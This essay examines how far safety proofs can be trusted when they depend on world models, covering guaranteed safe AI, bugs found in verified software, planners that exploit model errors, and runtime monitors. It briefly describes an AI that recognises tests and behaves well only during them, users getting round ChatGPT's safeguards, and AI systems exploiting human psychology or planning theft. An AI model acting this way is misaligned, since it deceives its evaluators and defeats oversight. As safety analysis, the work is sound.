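Many questions do not depend on the density in a particular week. The pond's owner, for example, may only want to know the average number of fish over several years. In the demonstration by Frigg and colleagues, the two distributions looked more alike again by weeks 16 and 32, and both resembled the long-run distribution of the logistic map. A forecaster could know that distribution well and still be unable to predict the density in week eight. Climate modellers similarly predict typical conditions over decades, and Nabergall and colleagues report that small changes to a model usually leave those conditions much the same.

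Frigg and colleagues warn that similar equations may not behave similarly in the long run. In the logistic map, for example, replacing the 4 with 3.9603 changes one week's result by less than 0.01, but the population eventually settles into a cycle of four densities, about 0.50, 0.99, 0.04 and 0.15. The long-run average falls from 0.50 to 0.42, and densities near 0.7, which the original map keeps returning to, no longer occur. Averages are often more stable than individual forecasts, but modellers have to check this for each system. Climate is a harder case because the conditions that determine its averages are changing.

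### When "approximately right" is enough

Dethier (2021), in *Climate Models and the Irrelevance of Chaos*, argues that both sides pay too much attention to chaos and should ask instead whether an error becomes too large for the purpose before the forecast ends. The solar system is chaotic, but a small error takes about five million years to grow by a factor of e (about 2.7), so over a century it grows by only about 0.002 percent. Newton's equations are also slightly wrong for Mercury, and after a century they misplace the planet by about a fortieth of the Moon's apparent width. That is accurate enough for finding Mercury in the sky, but not for testing a theory of gravity.

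Small errors in a model can matter even when they don't grow over time. Dethier's example is the derivation of the law of gravity from the shape of planetary orbits. An elliptical orbit implies a force that weakens with the square of the distance if the Sun is at one focus, but one that increases in proportion to the distance if the Sun is at the centre. For a nearly circular orbit, seventeenth-century instruments could hardly distinguish these two positions. A forecaster should therefore ask whether the conclusion would hold under every change to the model that the evidence allows.

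The pond forecaster can estimate how long the model will be useful. If errors double each week and the model adds at most 0.005 of new error each week, the total error after n weeks can reach about 0.005 × (2ⁿ − 1). Forecasts would then stay within 0.1 of the true value for about four weeks. To extend this to eight weeks, the forecaster would need a law whose weekly error is below 0.0004. This calculation requires a limit on the weekly error, which the forecaster can get from comparing the model with past weeks only if the pond keeps behaving as it did.

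It also assumes that the model includes the right processes and gets them only slightly wrong, which may be false. Nabergall and colleagues give the example of the hole in the ozone layer over the poles. The hole depends on chemical reactions on the surface of high clouds in the presence of industrial gases called CFCs, and a model without those reactions would not produce it from any starting state. They suggest asking what kinds of equation could describe a given physical system. If physical laws rule out most of the changes to the equations that would spoil a forecast, small model errors may do little harm.

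Forecasters can avoid some of these questions if they have a long record of results. Berger and Smith (2019), in *On the Statistical Formalism of Uncertainty Quantification*, distinguish "weather-like" tasks, where people often make similar forecasts and soon learn the outcomes, from "climate-like" ones, where the outcome arrives long after the model is obsolete. Weather models are nonlinear and have known structural errors, yet they indicated a possible major storm over Britain 15 days before it struck in October 2013. Three days ahead, nearly all of the 51 simulations contained it. Forecasters can use the archive of past forecasts to judge how much to trust such a warning.

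An archive of past forecasts can also show which questions a flawed model is reliable for. Berger and Smith describe a gas trader who wants to know whether the forecast of gas consumption for a given day will later change by more than a certain amount. The probabilities from the weather simulations are not reliable for this question in general, but in tests on past forecasts they were arguably reliable for some sizes of change and some levels of probability. The trader can use the model in those cases and ignore it otherwise.

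For climate-like tasks, Berger and Smith recommend stating the probability of a "big surprise", meaning an outcome that no current model can reproduce. Suppose experts put this at 20 percent but have no idea what form the surprise would take. If the model gives an event a probability of 1 percent, the overall probability lies between 0.8 and 20.8 percent, depending on whether a surprise would rule the event out or make it certain. The range is wide because of the experts' 20 percent, which cannot be obtained from the model.

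## When does the environment model account for most of the risk left after a safety proof?

Berger and Smith's allowance for a "big surprise" has a counterpart in formal verification, because a safety proof also holds only inside a model. Such a proof has the form

if the environment behaves as the model W allows, then the system meets the specification φ.

For the delivery robot, pedestrians in W move at no more than 2 metres per second, and φ (phi) rules out any contact. The proof does not show how often real pedestrians exceed that speed.

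The environment model accounts for most of the risk left after a safety proof when harm is very unlikely within the model, and the model is more likely than the specification or the proof-checking software to be wrong in a harmful way. Some risk also remains because the specification may permit something harmful, or the proof-checking software may contain a mistake.

### Proofs about code and proofs about the world

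Some proofs need hardly any environment model because they concern only a program's inputs and outputs. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified using the proof language Lean. They proved, for example, that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. This result doesn't depend on any facts about roads or people, although anyone who runs the program still relies on the computer to execute it correctly.

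Engineers could prove that a robot's code sends a brake command within 50 milliseconds of its sensor reporting an obstacle. That would not prove that the robot never hits anyone, because the sensor might miss a child or the floor might be wet. The first property relates the code's inputs to its outputs, while the second relates inputs to outcomes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) draws this distinction and points out that proving properties of the second kind requires a model of the world.

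They propose a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that people will accept;
- a verifier, which produces evidence that others can check that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

The evidence may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it does, or an estimate of that limit that improves with more computation. The world model has to include every future effect relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where possible.

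Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach to testing alone because testers can overlook serious failures. Users got around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. Test results also carry over to real use only if the conditions are similar enough, and a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. A proof addresses the problem of overlooked failures, but only within the world model. People still have to compare that model with observations, and the comparison also depends on test conditions being similar enough to real use.

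### One in a billion, if the argument is sound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for the risk that remains when an argument for safety might be wrong. They wrote about scientific reports that give catastrophes a tiny probability, but the formula applies equally to a proof:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed).

The vertical bar means "given that", and an argument is sound if everything it depends on is adequate for the purpose. A report or a proof provides only P(harm | sound). Suppose this is one in a billion, the chance that the argument is flawed is one in a thousand, and the chance of harm if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of harm. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

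Lowering the proved figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total. Even a proof that harm is impossible would make only the first product zero.

Flaws in the safety argument account for most of the risk when the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance that a flaw leads to harm, is roughly larger than the proved figure. If the proved figure is one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, flaws dominate when more than about one in a million of them would lead to harm. If the proved figure is 1 percent, the same chance of a flaw can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so engineers would do better to improve the system than to worry about the argument.

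Ord and colleagues then separate three things that can be wrong with an argument, which are the background theory, the model derived from it and the calculations:

P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculations correct).

Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, is an example of a model failure. The designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, since nobody then knew about radioactive heating. A calculation error destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

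A machine-checked proof mainly helps with the third factor. Suppose the chance of a flaw is 0.0001 for the theory, 0.01 for the model and 0.01 for the calculations, or about 2 percent in total. If a proof reduces the last to one in a million, the total falls to about 1 percent, and the model accounts for nearly all of it. (A safety proof needs a fourth factor for whether the specification describes what people actually want.)

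Some evidence supports putting the chance of a flawed argument at one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. They also cite studies suggesting that hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 or 2 percent of the time. These figures are evidence that careful people make mistakes, but we can infer little from them about how often an environment model is wrong. The probability of harm given a flaw is even harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge, and a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

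### Two particle colliders

Their main case shows both difficulties. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis used natural cosmic-ray collisions in space to put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

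The safety case did have a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such collisions are safe, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original. This example therefore supports the claim that experts miss important flaws, but correcting this flaw did not change the conclusion.

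The main worry about the larger collider at CERN was that it would create black holes. Ord and colleagues asked how small the risk would have to be to be acceptable. If people would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and 6.5 billion lives are at stake, then P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed) must be below 0.00000015. Even if the safety argument had only one chance in 10,000 of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no argument for a figure that low, and wanted more work on the question.

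They did praise the structure of CERN's case, which made three arguments, the second needed only if the first failed and the third only if both did. The first was that several physical theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. The second was that any that did not evaporate could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their electric charge, which known physics suggests they could not do. The third was that any that were both stable and neutral would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

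This structure is also their reply to the objection that nobody can remove the chance of a flaw. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Engineers can use the same idea, but only if the arguments depend on different assumptions. Two proofs that rely on the same environment model share its errors, just as two cooling pumps can share a design flaw. A second proof checker protects against a faulty checker, but not against a jogger who moves faster than the model assumes. A soft bumper on the robot helps in that case because it works however fast people move.

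Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the report's figure. But when the figure is one in a billion, almost any other estimate is higher.

They also considered whether their argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. Their own argument might also be wrong. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that readers should take the report's figure of one in a billion at face value, and only a 10 percent chance that the risk is one in a million, the overall risk is about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

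### A million steps

The formula treats the environment model as either adequate or flawed for the whole period of use. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound for a system that acts repeatedly. Suppose that engineers have proved a system safe for n steps relative to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that it is right at the first step is at least 1 − ε, the probability that it is right at the first two is at least (1 − ε)², and so on. If the model is right at every step, the proof applies, so

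P(specification met for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The steps don't have to be independent, as long as ε is an upper bound on the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. The table gives the guaranteed probability for three values of ε.

| Chance of a model error per step | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 37% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 0.000001 | 99% | 37% | almost 0 |
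| 0.00000001 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

A model that is wrong once in a million steps therefore gives a guarantee of 37 percent over a million steps. To guarantee 99 percent over the same number of steps, ε has to be about one in a hundred million.

It takes a long time to show by testing that the error rate is as low as one in a hundred million. If that were the true rate, the chance of seeing no errors in N steps would be (1 − 0.00000001)ᴺ, which falls to 5 percent after about 300 million steps. Engineers who want 95 percent confidence therefore need about 300 million steps without an error, 300 times the million steps they want to guarantee. If the robot makes one decision per second, a million steps take less than 12 days and the test takes nine and a half years. A hundred robots could finish it in about five weeks.

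The same arithmetic applies to testing without a proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a car that drives a million miles without needing intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that failed exactly that often would still have a 37 percent chance of passing. For 95 percent confidence, the car would have to drive about three million miles without needing intervention.

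The test steps also have to represent the conditions in which people will use the system. If the model is wrong about ice, 300 million steps in summer won't reveal the error. The system itself can also change those conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to autonomous cars and become more aggressive around them.

The bound is a worst case, because a wrong model need not cause harm. A jogger on the far side of the street violates the robot's model without being in danger. Suppose that only one model error in a thousand leads to a collision, and that after each of the others the robot returns to a situation the proof covers. With one error per million steps, the chance of a collision in a million steps is then about 0.1 percent, while the bound is 63 percent. But engineers need evidence for the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is the same quantity that Ord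 and colleagues found so hard to estimate.

What counts as an error also depends on the model. A model that predicts a pedestrian's exact position is wrong by at least a millimetre at nearly every step, which makes ε close to 1 and the bound useless. The bound is useful for models that allow a range of behaviour, such as any speed up to 2 metres per second, because they are wrong only when behaviour falls outside that range. Engineers who use an exact model instead have to limit how far its small errors can grow.

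### Where verified software has failed

Software developers have used proofs long enough for researchers to look at what went wrong afterwards. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They reviewed and tested the code, and spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They found none there. They found 16 bugs elsewhere:

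- eleven in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk;
- three in the verification tools;
- two in the specifications.

All 11 bugs in the shim layer came from a mismatch between the verified code's assumptions about its surroundings and what this connecting code did. The proof for one system, Chapar, was correct for a reliable network, but the system sent its messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could keep users of one server from ever seeing an update.

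The tool bugs were also serious. In one case, the build tool reported that code had passed when the program that searched for proofs had crashed, even if the code contained a plainly false statement. One of the two supposed specification bugs was a matter of definition, and the developers did not accept it as a bug.

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used systems without proofs. They found that 12 of the 555 reported bugs were in the protocols. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Still, the results suggest that proofs prevented a kind of mistake that experienced developers still make.

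Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, found a similar pattern in compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. They generated random programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results, which revealed more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness, they found six errors in the unverified part that first reads the source code. Two more bugs arose because CompCert's description of a processor, a small environment model, left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After about six years of processor time, they had found no errors in the verified middle part, where every other compiler they tested had bugs.

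*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) also reports that none of the known problems in CompCert were in the verified parts, and that most were in the last stage, which prints the machine instructions. An AI agent made 105 million test runs on lean-zip and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also found a 156-byte file that could crash an unverified part of lean-zip.

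In cryptography, more of the errors have been in specifications. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) describes nine years of experience with HACL*, a verified library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications they had verified the code against. Users more often found bugs in the unverified connecting code, which has about 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 lines generated from verified code.

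Bhargavan wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code of a newer library, libcrux. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) later reported 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these had caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four, including a wrong constant, were in verified specification and proof code.

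*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives an example of a program that was wrong despite a correct proof. AI agents wrote an encryption routine and proved that it met its specification. The specification packed two bits of a message into each number, which is right for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and only tests with known answers for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

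The proof checker can also fail. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a flaw, since fixed, that let Lean accept proofs of false statements.

These studies count bugs rather than measure risk, and researchers find more bugs where they look harder. They still suggest that when software depends on a network or a processor, assumptions about it are a common source of failure. In the distributed systems, such assumptions were the largest source. When the program has to implement a complicated standard, the specification can matter as much. A proof about a robot probably leaves a larger share of the risk in the environment model, because pedestrians' behavior isn't documented the way networks and processors are.

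An assumption about the environment can also be false from the start. Suppose engineers assume that a test network is isolated and prove that an AI system running on it cannot affect outside computers. If someone has connected the network to the internet by mistake, the proof is still correct, but it does not apply to the test.

### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

The per-step bound needs a limit on how often the model is wrong, and that frequency depends on what the system does. Suppose a robot's map shows a few locked doors as open. A robot that searches for the shortest route will try one whenever it seems to offer a shortcut, so it will meet the map's errors much more often than a robot that wanders at random, which will rarely try those doors.

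A small calculation shows how searching has this effect. Suppose the model's score for each plan is the plan's true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error each come from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If a planner picks the best-scoring of ten plans, the score averages 2.2 and the true value 1.1. If it picks the best-scoring of 1,000, the score averages 4.6 and the true value 2.3. The longer search finds a better plan on average, but the gap between score and true value is about twice as large. If the search also reaches unfamiliar actions, where the errors are much larger than the real differences between plans, more searching can make the chosen plan worse.

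Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this with world models that other teams had trained and released. These models predict what a camera will show after a series of actions. In a task called Wall, the planner had to find a way through a door between two rooms. In each of 30 rounds, it tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 that the model predicted would end closest to the goal, and generated new sequences similar to those. Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, for each of 148 problems.

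The success rate rose to 56 percent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 percent after 30 and 28 percent after 60. The model's predictions kept improving throughout. By round 30, the planner was failing 64 of the 122 problems it had solved at some point. In all 61 cases where the team could compare the successful plan with the failed one, the model ranked the failed plan higher.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

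On the Wall task, the model's predicted distance from the goal barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, and other measures of whether the predicted outcome looked unusual did little better. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data reduced the losses on Wall from 52 to 37 percent, but made no difference in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. In that task the actions were mostly ordinary, and the model's errors came only from their combination.

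A different check worked much better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the movement between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match. This raised the success rate on Wall from 39 to 76 percent without changing the world model. Part of the original problem was that some positions recorded in the training data disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected positions reached 82 percent.

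These planners had no safety proofs, but a verifier that relied on the same kind of model would have the same weakness. If it approves a thousand plans as safe and the system picks the most rewarding one, that plan may well be rewarding because the model has missed a danger. For example, the plan might be to drive fast past a doorway that the model treats as always empty.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of strategies. The paper proves that when a system can choose from a large enough range of strategies, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable unless it ranks all of them correctly or treats them all as equally good. The theorem does not show that the system will choose a misranked strategy or that the misranking will be large. The paper also derives a "safe horizon", a limit on how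 far ahead a system can plan before misrankings larger than a chosen size become possible.

Other experiments give mixed results. *CriticJEPA* (2026) found that extra optimisation in a maze task mostly improved the model's score and did little for the actual result. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual rewards in a task where a jointed pendulum has to swing upright. It suggests the gaps were small because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found that all of them overestimated reward by nearly the same amount. Adding a more powerful optimiser to a planner that samples plans at random did not noticeably increase exploitation of the model's errors.

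A more accurate model may not prevent the problem. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that searching could reduce performance even with a highly accurate model, and that correcting overestimates of future reward mattered more than improving the model's accuracy. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also conclude that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety.

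Engineers who use the per-step bound therefore have to measure ε on the actions the planner selects. A rate measured while people drive the robot may be much too low once the planner takes over, and the true rate may change again if the planner has more time to search.

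## Can a model of an open-ended world be good enough for a safety guarantee?

The delivery robot's error rate can change because its planner changes or because the street does. An environment is open-ended if nobody can list in advance everything that might affect the outcome, and most places where people live and work are open-ended. Chess, by contrast, is a closed world. Its rules list every piece and every legal move, so a proof about a chess program can cover everything that could happen on the board.

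A street has no fixed list of variables. The engineers' model may include pedestrians, kerbs and parked cars, but next year people may start riding a kind of scooter that did not exist when the model was written. Statisticians would call this problem M-open, because nobody can write down the true model. Also, no validation domain covers the conditions the robot will meet. The wind-tunnel engineers had to predict the temperature at a pressure they had never tested, but they at least knew which quantity would change, and by how much.

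People also adapt to the robot. Children or thieves may discover that it stops whenever someone steps in front of it. The robots themselves change the street by using it. If a few hundred of them crowd the pavement, pedestrians may start walking in the road, which the model does not predict. Dalrymple and colleagues think that the use of powerful AI will create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a robot's surroundings, body and tasks all change over its working life, so it always has to keep exploring cautiously.

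These changes undermine a guarantee that depends on a measured error rate. Suppose tests correctly show that the model is wrong once in a hundred million steps, which is enough for a 99 percent guarantee over a million steps. If changes in the street then double the error rate every month, it reaches about one in 24,000 after a year, and the chance of completing the next million steps without an error is practically zero.

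### Known physics, unknown cells

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world well enough to prove anything strong about how an AI system will affect it. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes his critique and a talk by the software developer Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive.

Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to use. A proof about a self-driving car therefore applies only to a rough approximation of the road. Even with perfect rules, predictions would require data about the starting state, which for many serious threats means data about human bodies and brains. He notes that one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell.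 A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus would do to it could mean simulating years.

Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, disagrees about the physics. He replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity already give physicists a complete set of fundamental laws for everything in ordinary experience, and that the exceptions, such as black holes and the early universe, do not matter to a robot. He also argued that engineers do not have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones so that they can be proved safe.

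Knowing the fundamental laws does not remove the need for approximation, though Omohundro may well be right about the laws themselves. Engineers know the equations for air flow but still have to use turbulence models, which reintroduce model-form uncertainty. Modelling a street full of people requires much more approximation than modelling the air around a wing.

Dalrymple, Omohundro and their colleagues also concede Dickson's point about data, acknowledging in a footnote to their paper that even a perfect model of physics would not be enough for safety. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. People have to infer those facts from observations and allow cautiously for what they do not know.

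Designing the robot so that its safety can be proved is a better reply, but this works only for the machine, not for its surroundings. Engineers can give the robot a braking program simple enough to verify and sensors with well-understood faults, but they cannot control how pedestrians behave.

The two sides also have different proposals in mind for DNA synthesisers, machines that make DNA to order and that someone could use to make a dangerous virus. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds describes a proposal by Omohundro and Max Tegmark to require these machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. He says this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is far easier, because the machine could compare each order with a list instead of simulating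 a body. But a list contains only known dangers, so a newly designed virus might pass.

Dickson also says that advocates of the approach want failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe objects that the safety specification can itself allow some probability of harm, so the aim is a risk that people can quantify. This correction matters because engineers build many useful things with imperfect models. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. However, bridge designers can learn from a long record of earlier bridges, and the wind does not change in response to their designs.

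### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but he thinks some of its advocates claim too much. He says that someone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has taken the original problem and "just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince everyone else that the model matches the world closely enough, so he would rather developers did threat modelling directly, by listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

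Dalrymple and colleagues consider a stronger version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough even in principle. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. Their simplest example is the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ.

This works for uncertainty that someone has included in the model. If the engineers suspect that some pedestrians move faster than 2 metres per second, they can assign that a probability, which will lower the guarantee. But the guarantee will be too high if nobody has thought of the new scooters. The error rate ε is meant to cover such surprises too, but someone has to justify its size, and past errors are weak evidence for it when the street keeps changing.

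Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that many of the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans very reliably. Such a system would need a good model of the world, so if people can build the system, someone can build the model. The central claim of *General agents contain world models* (2025) is similar.

The argument has some force, because a world too chaotic for anyone to predict would also hinder a malicious planner. But a model can be good enough for an attacker and still be useless to a defender. An AI system that plans to steal money needs only one plan to work. It can watch what happens, correct its mistakes and try again, and it is dangerous even if it succeeds one time in ten. A guarantee of at most one failure in a million has to hold for every plan the system might choose, and the defender gets no second attempt.

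The accurate model might also exist only inside the AI system, in a form that people cannot read. Some harm requires no accurate plan. For example, a robot may run someone over because its model of the street is poor.

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, any of which could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it in any other way.

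This reply counts against Hatfield-Dodds too, since a list of threats can be incomplete in the same way as a world model. But it only compares the approach with its rivals. If no method can ensure safety in a given environment, a proof cannot either, and calling the result a guarantee would mislead people. Methods also differ in how much they assume. Relying on the robot's soft bumper, for example, requires assuming much less than a proof of avoidance does.

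Making assumptions explicit is useful because other people can dispute them and the system can check some of them while it runs. However, people cannot write down assumptions they have not noticed making.

### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column applies their levels to the delivery robot.

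| Level | World model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with the assumptions left implicit in the training data | A controller trained on videos of streets |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A network that predicts the next camera image |
| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, tested on whether it gives enough weight to models that people have proposed | A generator that rates a published crowd model as plausible |
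| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | A crowd model that traffic engineers have checked |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A model of the brakes derived from mechanics |
| 5 | None, because the property holds in every possible world | A program that answers every obstacle report with a brake command |

At level 4, "sound" means that the simplified model allows for everything the real system could do, and possibly more.

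Level 5 would solve the problem of open-endedness completely, but few properties of practical interest qualify. For example, no program can guarantee for every possible world that the robot never hits anyone, because in some possible worlds a person falls from a balcony directly in front of it.

The ranking does not show which approaches are likely to succeed. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, engineers can write a good model by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they have for aircraft controllers. They may not be able to for a system that deals with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, and a machine would then have to learn or generate the model. The strongest levels are therefore hardest to reach in the most open-ended cases, where people would most want them.

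The checks at levels 2 and 3 compare the model with what people already know. They should catch a model that omits friction, which physicists know about, but they cannot be relied on to catch one that omits a process no expert has thought of.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest combining strong models of a system's sensors with weaker models of its interactions with people. This is sensible, but a proof about outcomes depends on every model it uses. If a vehicle's brake model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong and its model of crowds has a one-in-a-hundred chance, a proof that needs both has about a one-in-a-hundred chance of starting from a false premise.

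### Every behaviour in a range

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would amount to a general artificial intelligence. Instead, they propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of these behaviours. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. Like an interval, the set has no probabilities attached.

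A short calculation shows what this gains and what it costs. Suppose a system takes 100 steps and a failure at any step causes harm. If the failure rate is exactly 0.001 per step, the risk is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 percent.

If the engineers will say only that the rate is no higher than 0.01, the worst case is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

The second figure is much less reassuring, but it requires much less knowledge. It holds as long as the rate never exceeds 0.01, even if the rate varies from step to step or people change their behaviour in response to the system's actions. Sets are therefore better suited than a single prediction to modelling people who adapt.

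The guarantee still does not cover events outside the set. If the new scooters raise the failure rate to 0.05 per step, the risk of failure over 100 steps is 99.4 percent, and nothing in the original calculation indicates this.

Engineers can make the set larger, but this leaves the system with fewer safe actions. A person who is free to walk anywhere can walk into a robot that is standing still, so engineers would first have to relax the specification from "no contact" to "no contact while the robot is moving". Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and takes one second to stop, covering half a metre as it brakes. If people move at up to 2 metres per second, the robot has to start braking whenever someone in front of it is within 2.5 metres. If the set includes sprinters who run at 10 metres per second, that distance grows to 10.5 metres, and the robot would hardly move on a busy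 pavement.

The human body limits the set of possible movements, because nobody can run much faster than 12 metres per second. A similar limit is harder to find for what people think. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would construct a sound set for human psychology, which an AI system might learn to exploit. The safest assumption is that a person who reads a message might do anything afterwards, but then a verifier could not approve any message.

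### Checks during use

Since nobody can be sure that the set is large enough, engineers can also have the system check its assumptions while it operates. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car with monitors that compare actual driving conditions with the world model's assumptions. If an assumption fails, or seems about to fail, a backup system takes over. The backup has a weaker guarantee, perhaps only that the car will stop safely, but it relies on weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

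Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, goes further, proposing that verification continue for as long as the system learns. Most existing methods for verifying a system as it learns need an accurate model of the dangers or fully known dynamics, or work only on small problems. Delgrange writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings.

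Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mainly in the central corridor, then finds a rarely used shortcut that its model predicts is safe. Forklifts use the shortcut but do not appear in the training data. A verifier that tracked how well the data cover each part of the building would mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot would stay out until it had learned more. Delgrange presents this as a research agenda, so there are no results yet on how well the whole scheme would work.

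This kind of coverage would help with a planner that seeks out the unfamiliar places where its model is wrong. It would help less if forklifts started using the central corridor, where the robot already has plenty of data. The robot would have to notice the change and update its model, and according to *Towards Safe World Models*, errors can persist through updates.

A monitor also has to warn early enough. Suppose a jogger runs towards the delivery robot at 4 metres per second, twice the speed that the model allows. If the robot first sees the jogger 10 metres away, it has at least 2 seconds, because the two approach each other at no more than 5 metres per second. That is enough time to measure the jogger's speed and then stop. If the jogger comes round a corner 3 metres away, they may meet in less than 0.75 seconds. The robot needs one second to stop, so the monitor could detect the violation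 perfectly and still not prevent the collision.

In other cases there may be no safe state to switch to, or the harm may come too late for the monitor to detect. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air, and bad medical advice from a chatbot may do its damage weeks after the conversation. Human supervisors may not prevent these harms either, because, as *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* points out, operators tend to rely too much on predictions that look authoritative.

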